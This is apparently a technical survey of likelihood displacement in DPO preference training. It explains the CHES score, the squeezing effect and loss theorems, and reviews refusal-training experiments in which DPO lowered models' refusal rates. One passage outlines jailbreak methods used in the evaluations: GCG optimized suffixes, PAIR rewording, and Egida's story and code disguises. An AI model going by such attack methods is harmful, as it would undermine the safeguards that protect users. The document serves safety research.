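m + S + Σ α⁺(h⁺·h⁺) − Σ α⁻(h⁺·h⁻)

The first sum covers all pairs of positions within the chosen response, and the second covers all pairs between the two responses. The term m is never negative, and S depends on the output vectors that compete for the first token. If we drop m and S and set every α to 1, we get ||H⁺||² − H⁺·H⁻, which is the CHES score with its sign reversed.

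Setting every α to 1 is a rough approximation. Across the three models and two datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, only just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Coefficients are also close to zero for tokens that the model predicts confidently, yet CHES counts those tokens in full. Treating the hidden states as free variables is another simplification, because in a real network the same layers produce all of them. *ECHO* (2026) describes shifts in preference training that affect the hidden states at every position at once, and shows that, to first order, only the part of such a shift along one direction changes the loss. The case for CHES therefore rests mainly on whether it predicts what happens in training.

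### Ranking real preference pairs

Razin and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two collections of preference pairs for general instructions, using the open models OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. They sorted the pairs by score and took subsets of 512 around the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO, for one pass of 16 updates, and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses.

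On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The likelihood of chosen responses fell sharply in the highest-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, another loss based on the margin.

They ran the same test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had linked small edit distances to chosen responses becoming less likely. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at almost every level of similarity, and the few decreases were small.

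This is consistent with the sentiment experiment, where the two responses differed by a single word and the chosen one became less likely. Edit distance may identify overlapping gradients when the responses are near-copies, but such pairs are probably scarce in ordinary chat data. It misses pairs that say similar things in different words, which can still have similar hidden states.

Response length also affects the score, which complicates the result. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same and has norm 1, a pair with a 10-token chosen response and a 20-token rejected response scores 200 − 100 = 100. Swapping the lengths gives 200 − 400 = −200. In the real data, high-scoring pairs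 often had a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer chosen one.

Length could itself cause displacement, since a longer rejected response has more token gradients to sum and may well have a larger overall gradient. But the comparison included no ranking by length alone, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from similarity of content. Razin and colleagues also define a version of the score that uses averages instead of sums, and they use this version to filter safety data.

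A pair that causes displacement can still be worth training on. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested CHES filtering on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, and the model performed better when the filter kept 90% of the pairs than when it kept 50%. Computing the CHES scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors.

### Overlap with other pairs

A response's gradient can also overlap with those of responses to other prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also made responses with a similar meaning more likely. With many pairs, these effects interfere with each other, which the paper suggests may cause displacement.

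For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues derived when training on another preference pair makes a given pair's preferred token less likely. If the hidden states of the two prompts have a positive inner product, as they did for all the prompts they checked, this happens in two cases. Either the other pair rejects the token that the given pair prefers, or it compares two other tokens and prefers the one that is already the more likely answer to the given pair's prompt.

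Refusal training can easily produce the first situation. If a dataset rewards refusals of dangerous requests and penalizes refusals of harmless ones, the same words appear in the chosen response in some pairs and in the rejected response in others.

### Two single-token results that seem to conflict

Razin and colleagues gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a statement, asked whether the model would say it, and trained for 100 DPO steps on one prompt with a single-token pair such as "Yes" over "No". The preferred token became less likely in all their single-token experiments, with its probability dropping by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over the runs for each pair. According to the theorem about frozen hidden states, training on one single-token pair can never make the preferred token less likely.

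These figures are the largest drops between any two points in training, and some followed a steep rise. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" rose from about 0.09 to 0.96 and then fell to 0.27, still above its starting point. With Llama-3-8B it fell from 0.99 to 0.03, so at most 0.03 of any earlier gain remained. The theorem rules out even a temporary fall.

The difference lies in what training can change. Yuan and colleagues froze the hidden state and trained only the output vectors, while Razin and colleagues trained the whole model and let the hidden state move in their theory as well. A moving hidden state adds a second term to the change in the preferred token's log-probability:

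||h||² × (1 − p_w + p_l) + (u_w − ū)·(u_w − u_l)

Here u_w and u_l are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, and ū is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The new term can be negative, and it decreases as u_w and u_l become more alike, if their lengths and the other tokens' contributions stay the same.

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show the effect. Suppose the hidden state is (0.5, 0.5), and the preferred, rejected and third tokens have output vectors (4, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 5). Their probabilities are about 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38. The table gives the change in each log-probability, divided by the step size.

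| | Preferred token | Rejected token | Third token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state frozen | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.08 | +1.00 |
| Hidden state free to move | −0.88 | −2.88 | +2.62 | +2.00 |

The preferred and rejected vectors are nearly parallel, so the hidden state can separate them only by moving in the direction of their small difference, (0, 1). The third token's vector extends much further in that direction, so that token gains the most. The margin grows twice as fast as with a frozen state, but the preferred token becomes less likely.

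Changes to the hidden state can make the preferred token less likely, but they don't always. If the preferred and rejected tokens hold all the probability between them, the added term equals p_l × ||u_w − u_l||², which cannot be negative, so the preferred token still becomes more likely. This may explain why the single-token answers became more likely in the GPT-2 sentiment experiment, where SFT had taught the model only two labels. In the trials by Razin and colleagues, SFT had used nine different answers, including "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Certainly", so other tokens could gain the probability that the preferred one lost.

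## Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. The DPO loss has no term for those other responses. When a refusal becomes less likely, this does harm only if unsafe responses become more likely.

The two logged texts themselves hold very little probability. A particular 100-token refusal might start at 0.00003, so eliminating it would free almost no probability. Large amounts can move only if similar refusals become less likely too. Experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) show this happening. Ren trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and tracked many types of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected texts.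 During DPO, every type became less likely. The probability of the rephrased chosen responses fell faster than that of the chosen response itself, which DPO directly pushes up.

*Rethinking DPO* reports a simpler measurement, the sum of the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. In its experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the sum declined gradually, which means probability moved to other responses, but the sum doesn't show which ones.

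### Harmless and harmful displacement

Likelihood displacement can be benign or catastrophic, depending on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues detect it by checking whether the average log-probability of the chosen responses has fallen while the loss improved. Because this check uses only the chosen responses, it can give the same result whether "I can't help with that" loses probability to "Sorry, I can't assist with this" or to burglary instructions.

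A very large fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless. In the single-prompt trials described earlier, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" almost to zero. By the end of training, the largest gains went to "yes" with a space in front (up 0.69) and "yes" without one (up 0.26). These are separate tokens, but a user would read them as the same answer.

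### Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never"

The displacement was more worrying when the two tokens had similar meanings. Some statements expressed the view that the ends justify the means, and SFT had trained the models to answer them with "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps". Razin and colleagues then ran DPO on one such prompt at a time, with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one. Both words reject the statement, so the model only had to learn which to use.

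| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Five steps of training OLMo-1B to choose between two negative answers raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40. "Yes" had one of the three largest increases in all eight runs where the loss fell steadily.

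The gain did not last. By step 25, the biggest gainers in OLMo-1B were "no" and "No", each with a leading space, which had gained 0.90 and 0.09. They were still the biggest gainers at step 100, so the displacement was harmful only at first. In Gemma-2B, tokens such as "yes" and "Yeah" were among the top three gainers in only a few of the ten runs, and only early on. After 100 steps, "No" itself was 0.84 above its starting point, so its fall from 0.65 to 0.44 was temporary. The "Sure" over "Yes" trial with Llama-3-8B ended similarly, with "Sure" 0.86 above its starting point.

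These later results make the trials less alarming, but the early results still matter. A normal training run uses each pair only once or a few times, so five steps on one prompt may be closer to practice than 100, although a normal run also includes many other pairs.

The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. In OLMo-1B without SFT, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and no token with an opposite meaning was among those that gained most. In Gemma-2B without SFT, however, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average by step five and was among the tokens that gained most in seven of ten runs. Replacing DPO with IPO made less difference for OLMo-1B, where "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and "Yes" and "Sure" again gained probability.

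### Why "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

The explanation lies in the tokens' output vectors. If the hidden state can move, a DPO step on a single-token pair moves it in the direction u_w − u_l, the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. Razin and colleagues proved that the log-probability of any other token z then changes at a rate proportional to

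u_z · (u_w − u_l) + a term that is the same for all the other tokens

The biggest gains in log-probability therefore go to the tokens whose vectors point furthest along the difference, whatever they mean.

Suppose the output vectors have two coordinates. The first separates negative answers from positive ones, and the second tracks an unrelated property of the word. "No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, so the difference between their vectors is (0, 1). The table shows one DPO step from a hidden state of (0.4, 0.3), with the changes divided by the step size.

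| Token | Output vector | Inner product with (0, 1) | Probability before | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.385 | −0.34 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −1 | 0.285 | −1.84 |
| Maybe | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.157 | +0.41 |
| Yes | (−2, 4) | 4 | 0.173 | +3.41 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.5, as intended. But the update is zero in the first coordinate, which distinguishes negative answers from positive ones. "Yes" gains most because it has the largest second coordinate. If the pair had been "Yes" over "No", the difference would have been (−5, 4), which keeps the first coordinate. Its inner product with "Never" is −19, so the step would have pushed the model away from negative answers in general.

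Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in the pairs they measured, even though real output vectors have thousands of coordinates and no single coordinate stands for negation. They split each difference vector into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part was always larger, so most of the update had no direct connection with the preferred token.

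The theorem may also explain why "Yes" gained probability first in OLMo-1B and " no" later. It concerns log-probabilities, so a token that starts with a tiny probability can have the fastest relative growth and still take many steps to become likely. The token " no" may have been better aligned with the difference than "Yes" but much less likely at the start.

For responses of several tokens, the corresponding formula also depends on the hidden states, and Razin and colleagues say it is hard to characterize which kinds of response will gain probability. They therefore studied refusal training, where a judge can easily sort responses into safe and unsafe, and found that refusal rates fell.

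### The squeezing effect

Ren and Danica Sutherland proposed another mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. It concerns the downward push on the rejected response. In the simplest case, the hidden state stays fixed, only the output vectors change, and training pushes down one token. If the push has strength s, the tokens' scores change as follows:

rejected token: −s × (1 − p_l)

any other token i: +s × p_i

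Here p_l and p_i are the tokens' current probabilities. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase.

Ren gives an intuitive reason for this. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Training can lower the probability by lowering the token's own score or by raising that sum. The quickest way to raise the sum is to increase its largest term.

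Suppose a model has four possible first tokens after a dangerous prompt. "Sure" opens a compliant answer, "Sorry" opens a refusal, "Well" could open either, and "Step" opens a numbered list of instructions. The table shows one push of strength 1 on either "Step" or "Sure".

| Token | Before | After pushing down "Step" | After pushing down "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
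| Well | 0.0999 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Step | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

When training pushes down "Step", which had a probability of only 0.0001, the probability of "Sure" rises by 0.10. Nearly all of that increase comes from "Sorry" and "Well". The model becomes less likely to start with "Step", as intended, but also less likely to refuse. Pushing down "Sure" instead spreads its lost probability over the other tokens, including the refusal token.

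Ren's analysis shows that two of these changes always happen, whatever the starting probabilities: the penalized token becomes less likely, and the most likely of the remaining tokens becomes more likely. The other tokens tend to lose probability when the model strongly favours one token and the penalized token is already rare. Squeezing therefore reinforces what the model already tends to do. If "Sorry" had started at 0.70 and "Sure" at 0.20, penalizing "Step" would have made the model safer.

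Preference data often creates the conditions for squeezing. Many datasets contain rejected responses that were written by people or other models and that the model being trained would rarely produce. DPO lowers their probability further. Squeezing should be weaker when the rejected responses are sampled from the model itself, because they start out more likely.

The four-token example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response, which matters a great deal at the first token. If both pushes apply after the same text and only the output vectors change, the terms that raise the favourite's score cancel, so only the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens change. Squeezing can occur after the responses diverge, when the model predicts the rejected tokens from different text than the chosen ones. Squeezing at that stage directly affects how the model would continue an unsafe answer it has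 already begun, but it affects the opening of a new answer only to the extent that the network's parameters link the two predictions.

To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. Over eight passes of DPO, the summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63, while all the other responses they tracked became less likely. This fits the squeezing account well. But the top tokens don't necessarily form a sensible answer together, so we can't tell from this rise whether the model's answers became better or worse. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

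"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" also tested the idea by changing the SFT stage. If squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response more likely before DPO should weaken it. Qwen1.5-1.8B was trained on both the chosen and rejected responses, then put through the usual DPO. Other responses lost probability more slowly than in the standard procedure. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the standard model's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. These comparisons are better evidence that squeezing makes answers worse than the tracked probabilities alone, although the extra SFT may have helped in other ways. For refusal training, the same procedure would first teach the model to write the unsafe responses and then rely on DPO to remove them.

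Later work has refined the explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO's shrinking step size should limit their effect, but the paper finds that the gradient from rejected responses often stays too large. It attributes the problem to this unregulated gradient, not to preference optimization itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, because the push on rejected responses makes the model's errors grow fastest there. It proposes using an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

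It is useful to distinguish "likelihood displacement", the observed fall in the chosen response's probability, from the "squeezing effect", which is one possible cause. The 2026 paper treats the terms as synonyms. In the OLMo-1B trial, the probability of " no" rose by 0.90 by step 25, so it must have started at 0.10 or less. " no" is therefore unlikely to have been the most probable output initially, and the difference between the output vectors explains its rise better than squeezing does.

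### What the loss allows

Both mechanisms describe individual training steps, and the DPO loss gives no reason to expect that further training would undo the damage. The theorem by Fisch and colleagues shows how little the loss constrains a fully trained model. The theorem gives every response its own parameter, allows no response in more than one pair, leaves out prompts, and assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between zero and one.

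Under these assumptions, a model reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when the total probability of all the rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps a probability above zero, even if it is only one in a billion. The remaining probability can go to any response that isn't rejected in the data. A model could therefore stop producing the logged unsafe responses, answer almost every dangerous request with a different unsafe text, and still have the lowest possible loss.

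The result comes from treating a single label as certain. If the data contain one comparison and the refusal wins it, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the refusal always wins, which requires an infinite difference in reward. With more labels for each pair, the best-fitting difference would be finite if raters disagreed. If 80% of them preferred the refusal, the loss would be lowest when β times the growth in the margin equalled log 4. With β at 0.1, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the unsafe text's would have to grow about a millionfold. The labels would still determine only this ratio, so both probabilities could be very small.

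Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most pairs have only one or a few labels and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. The assumption of separate parameters is the weakest for refusal training. In a real model, a step that makes one set of burglary instructions less likely will often make similar instructions less likely too, which is why training on a limited number of unsafe texts can work at all. The theorem shows that the loss permits a very bad outcome, but not that training will reach it.

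Pipano and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the version of the reinforcement-learning problem mentioned earlier, whose drift penalty covers only the logged responses but which leads to the same DPO loss. Each logged response contributes a penalty of

β × p₀ × t log t

where p₀ is its reference probability and t is its new probability divided by p₀. The penalty is zero at t = 1, where nothing has changed. It is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If the penalty covered every response, the probability taken from the logged ones would add to the penalty somewhere else. Here it can move to unlogged responses at no cost.

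Suppose some unlogged response has a reward r_max at least as high as the reward of every logged response. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives the best value of t for a logged response with reward r:

t = exp((r − r_max) / β − 1)

This is never more than 1/e, so every logged response, chosen or rejected, keeps at most 37% of its reference probability. In the earlier example, the refusal would fall from 0.20 to at most about 0.074, and the unsafe text from 0.10 to at most about 0.037. At least 0.89 of the probability would then lie outside the pair, compared with 0.70 before training.

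Pipano and colleagues consider the assumption about rewards mild, because a prompt usually has only two logged responses and a better one probably exists. If the rewards are accurate, this shift in probability is desirable, since it favors the best unlogged response, which for a dangerous prompt might be a better-worded refusal. But the rewards come from a model fitted to the logged pairs, and those pairs don't directly constrain the scores of other responses, so an unlogged unsafe answer could get the highest score by mistake.

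The bound applies to solutions of the restricted problem, not to every model that DPO produces. The usual problem, with a penalty on all responses, leads to the same loss but has a solution that need not lower the probability of both responses. Minimizing that loss doesn't favor either solution. Pipano and colleagues used this analysis to design a replacement loss called SquaredPO.

### Why DPO often improves models anyway

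Still, DPO often improves models. *Rethinking DPO*, which measured the decline in the pair's total probability, also tested models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 23.03 after SFT and 25.25 after DPO. Razin and colleagues accept that DPO's success in general instruction following suggests displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy.

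This is plausible because most ordinary prompts have many good answers. A dangerous prompt also has many acceptable refusals, but the model can already produce many unsafe answers to it, and some of these may be close to its current most likely response.

A stronger defence of DPO is that the downward push is itself useful. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues studied the upward and downward pushes separately. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and collected the final models' answers to held-out prompts. Then, for earlier points in training, they calculated whether each push was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

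On prompts like those in the training data, the upward push accounted for most of the change in Pythia-2.8B. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the upward push moved both models towards their final answers early in training, while the downward push worked against it. Later the two pushes switched roles. Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push may help DPO generalize to unfamiliar prompts.

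The final answers could be bad, so moving towards them isn't necessarily an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed each push during the phase in which it worked against the final answers. Removing the downward push early lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the upward push late. Each push was useful even when it seemed to work in the wrong direction, perhaps because it kept the other from going too far.

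On this basis, Wang and colleagues warn against using the squeezing effect to explain whole DPO runs. When they trained on negative examples alone, the model did move steadily towards particular answers, which is consistent with squeezing. But in DPO the upward push acts at the same time, and the model changes between steps, so the effect of a single push may not persist. This is a fair objection to using the four-token example to predict a DPO run. It doesn't affect the results of Fisch and colleagues or Pipano and colleagues, which concern the loss rather than the path of training.

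The evidence for a benefit also comes from tests of helpfulness. A downward push that carries over to unfamiliar prompts could make refusals more common there, but it could equally make other unsafe answers more common. Win rates on helpfulness prompts can't show which happens.

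## What happened when models were trained to refuse

When refusal training makes a refusal less likely, researchers can check where the lost probability goes by having a judge label every sampled answer. Razin and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that DPO had sharply reduced two models' refusal rates, although it was meant only to raise them. Later studies have mostly used the same loss and ended up with safer models. They differ from the 2024 study most clearly in how they built their preference pairs.

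### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The experiment used SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that models should decline. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts and removed 15 that lacked either a human-labelled refusal or a human-labelled non-refusal. They trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts, and tested on the other 15%, about 65.

The experiments used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already declined most of these requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and the SORRY-Bench judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a small reward model called PairRM chose the preferred one, although choosing at random gave similar results. Each model was then trained on the pairs once in batches of 32, for about 12 updates.

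| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the held-out prompts showed similar drops. The runs contained no helpfulness data, so the drops can't be explained by the trade-off developers often accept, in which a model refuses less but becomes more helpful. One training prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were both short refusals, but after training it wrote the email.

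### Pairs of two refusals

For over 70% of the prompts, both of the model's answers were refusals. In these pairs, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response even though it is safe. Because neither response contains unsafe text, the pair's loss doesn't depend on how likely the model is to comply.

Suppose a model gives refusals worded like A with probability 0.40, refusals worded like B with probability 0.35, and unsafe answers with probability 0.25. Training then increases its preference for A over B until A is eight times as likely as B.

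| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | Unsafe answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 75% |
| A gains | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Unsafe answers gain | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 36% |

The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows, and the model's internal geometry determines which one training moves toward. Two refusals make a bad training pair because, as with "No" and "Never", the difference between them has little to do with refusing. The update can therefore push the model in a direction that happens to favour compliance.

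The squeezing effect explains this result less well, because the model had written both responses itself.

This problem gets worse as models get safer. If a model refused 90% of the time on every prompt, 81% of its sampled pairs would contain two refusals and only 18% would contain one refusal and one unsafe answer. Developers who repeatedly sample from a model and retrain it on the results would collect more and more pairs of refusals. SafeDPO's rule of discarding pairs with two unsafe responses wouldn't help, because it keeps pairs in which both are safe.

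### Four follow-up tests

To check the explanation, Razin and colleagues trained each model on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full dataset. The drop with two refusals is more informative, because with two non-refusals the chosen response itself complies with an unsafe request, which makes a drop easier to understand.

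They then tried three ways to prevent the drop:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two responses have the least similar hidden states. Same-label pairs tended to score higher than mixed ones, so they were more likely to be filtered out.
- They kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model directly for making the chosen response more likely.
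- They replaced the models' own answers with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench. Every pair now had a refusal as its chosen response and a non-refusal as its rejected one, both written by a varied set of other models.

All three methods prevented the drop. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the SFT term's weight had been tuned to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The changes in the chosen responses' log-probabilities don't follow the same order.

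| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

In the filtered run, Llama's chosen refusals became about a trillion times less likely on average, yet the model refused more often. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. With the SFT term, the chosen refusals became far more likely, but the refusal rate rose less.

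The filtering result has a weakness, because the filter also reduced the amount of training. Five per cent of 370 prompts is about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so training fell from about 12 updates to perhaps one. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Razin and colleagues report no run on a random subset of the same size, which would have separated the effect of the choice of pairs from that of the amount of training. Less training could explain why refusal rates didn't collapse, but not why they rose. They also don't report a run with a simpler filter that keeps every mixed pair and drops the rest, which wouldn't need hidden states.

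The human-labelled run also used different authors, only mixed pairs, and a learning rate one fifth as high. So its success fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the mix of labels made the difference.

Razin and colleagues found the same failure with IPO, and the same benefit from filtering. They don't claim that all refusal training fails this way. The models are now old and the dataset was tiny, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that a model can learn to comply from a preference dataset in which every prompt is unsafe and refusals are labelled as preferred.

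### Larger margins with slightly worse safety

Developers can't always find the safer of two datasets by choosing the one with larger margins. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two halves of the same data and found that the half with the larger margins produced the less safe model.

The researchers took 20,000 response pairs, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones, from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels answers separately for safety and preference. For each response, they estimated how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the response. They call this mutual information and treat it as a measure of how well the model understands the response. They then split the pairs at the median gap in mutual information between the two responses, keeping the same share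 of unsafe prompts in each half, and ran ordinary DPO on each half.

Training on the half with larger gaps produced larger reward margins throughout. But Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 trained on that half scored 1.28 percentage points lower on StrongReject and 4 points lower on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Both scores are the share of dangerous requests that received a safe answer. Qwen-2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

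These differences are small, about four answers out of 313 on StrongReject and eight out of 200 on XSTest's unsafe prompts. If we treat the answers as independent samples, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about four points. A second model showed differences in the same direction, which is slight evidence that they are not due to chance.

The experiment also split the data by mutual information, not by margin. The answers in pairs with a large gap may be easier to tell apart, perhaps because one is short and formulaic. A model can quickly reach a large margin on easy pairs while learning little that applies to new prompts, which Zhao and colleagues call overfitting. The experiment is therefore modest evidence against ranking datasets by the margins they produce. It doesn't show that widening the margin on a given pair makes a model less safe.

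### Studies in which DPO made models safer

Ordinary DPO on all 20,000 of these pairs usually made the models safer. The table gives the share of safe answers before and after training. GCG appends an optimized string of characters to a dangerous request, and PAIR uses a second model to reword the request up to 20 times.

| Model | StrongReject | XSTest, unsafe prompts | GCG attack | PAIR attack |
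|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 80.5% to 84.0% | 82.5% to 81.5% | 97.4% to 93.5% | 58% to 76% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.1% to 70.3% | 75.0% to 79.0% | 77.0% to 65.3% | 32% to 72% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 67.5% to 78.9% | 80.5% to 82.0% | 75.4% to 90.5% | 44% to 56% |

All three models gave more safe answers on StrongReject, which contains plain requests without an attack. Mistral gained 23 points there but lost almost 12 under GCG, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would wrongly predict the result of the other.

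For unsafe prompts, Zhao and colleagues used only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They trained Qwen with the same learning rate that Razin and colleagues had used when training on the models' own answers, so a high learning rate probably isn't the only reason for the collapse on SORRY-Bench.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, got clearer gains from a different kind of preference pair. They rewrote 2,949 dangerous requests with about 20 styles of attack, such as hiding the request in a story or code, to create Egida, a dataset of nearly 62,000 prompts. They gave the training prompts to four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and kept the prompts that got an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected response. The chosen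 response was a safe answer to the same prompt from one of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small.

Each model had between about 2,200 and 6,400 training pairs. Training reduced the attack success rate by 10–30% on topics and attack styles absent from the training data. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. The largest runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones at cloud prices.

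The attack prompts also solve the shortage of mixed pairs. A model that refuses nearly every plain request rarely gives an unsafe answer to train against, but it may give one under attack.

| Training pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, sampled | The model's own answer, usually a refusal | The model's own answer, usually a refusal | Refusal rates fell |
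| SORRY-Bench, human-labelled | Another model's refusal | Another model's non-refusal | Refusal rates did not fall |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, unsafe prompts | A safe answer from the dataset | An unsafe answer from the dataset | More safe answers to plain requests |
| Egida | Another model's safe answer | The model's own unsafe answer | Attacks succeeded less often |

In the three cases that avoided the failure, every rejected response to an unsafe prompt was an answer the model should avoid. This is the most plausible reason for the different outcomes, but the studies also differ in their models, the number of pairs and how they judge safety. Better safety scores also don't rule out displacement, which may have occurred harmlessly in the successful runs.

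### Who should write the refusals

Even if every pair must contain a refusal and an unsafe answer, a developer still has to decide where the refusal comes from. Training on the human-labelled SORRY-Bench pairs and on Egida, which both use refusals from other models, gave good results. But *More is Less* (2025), which compared several sources of preference data for safety training, found the lowest attack success rate when a reward model ranked the trained model's own answers. Using a stronger model's answers as the chosen responses gave the worst safety, and using a pool of answers from several models fell in between.

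*More is Less* attributes this order to how closely the training data resemble the model's own output. Another possible reason is that when a stronger model always writes the chosen response, the trained model can tell it from the rejected one by style. The margin can then grow without the model learning much about safety.

This seems to conflict with the SORRY-Bench experiment, in which the models' own answers caused the failure. The two results are compatible if familiar wording helps only when the pair also contains a real difference in safety. Ranking a model's own answers works well if some of them are unsafe, but when nearly all are refusals, the ranking is mostly between safe answers.

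*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of refusals more directly, using Index-1.9B, a small Chinese-English model with 1.9 billion parameters from the video platform Bilibili. In both versions of the safety data, the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer. In one version, the chosen response was a human-written refusal from a prepared collection. In the other, it was a refusal the SFT model wrote after being instructed to refuse in its system prompt.

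The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the SFT model gave their words low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities. Training on self-generated refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so Li and colleagues chose those refusals for the released model. They give no refusal rates or benchmark scores for the comparison, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

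Their example pair suggests that authorship may not be the only cause. The prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal apologizes, says it can't answer for now and invites another question, so it would fit any prompt. The self-generated refusal declines to give steps for creating computer viruses. If the same all-purpose refusal is the chosen response for hundreds of prompts, the easiest thing for a model to learn is to produce it for every prompt. Refusals might therefore work better when they address the request, whoever wrote them.

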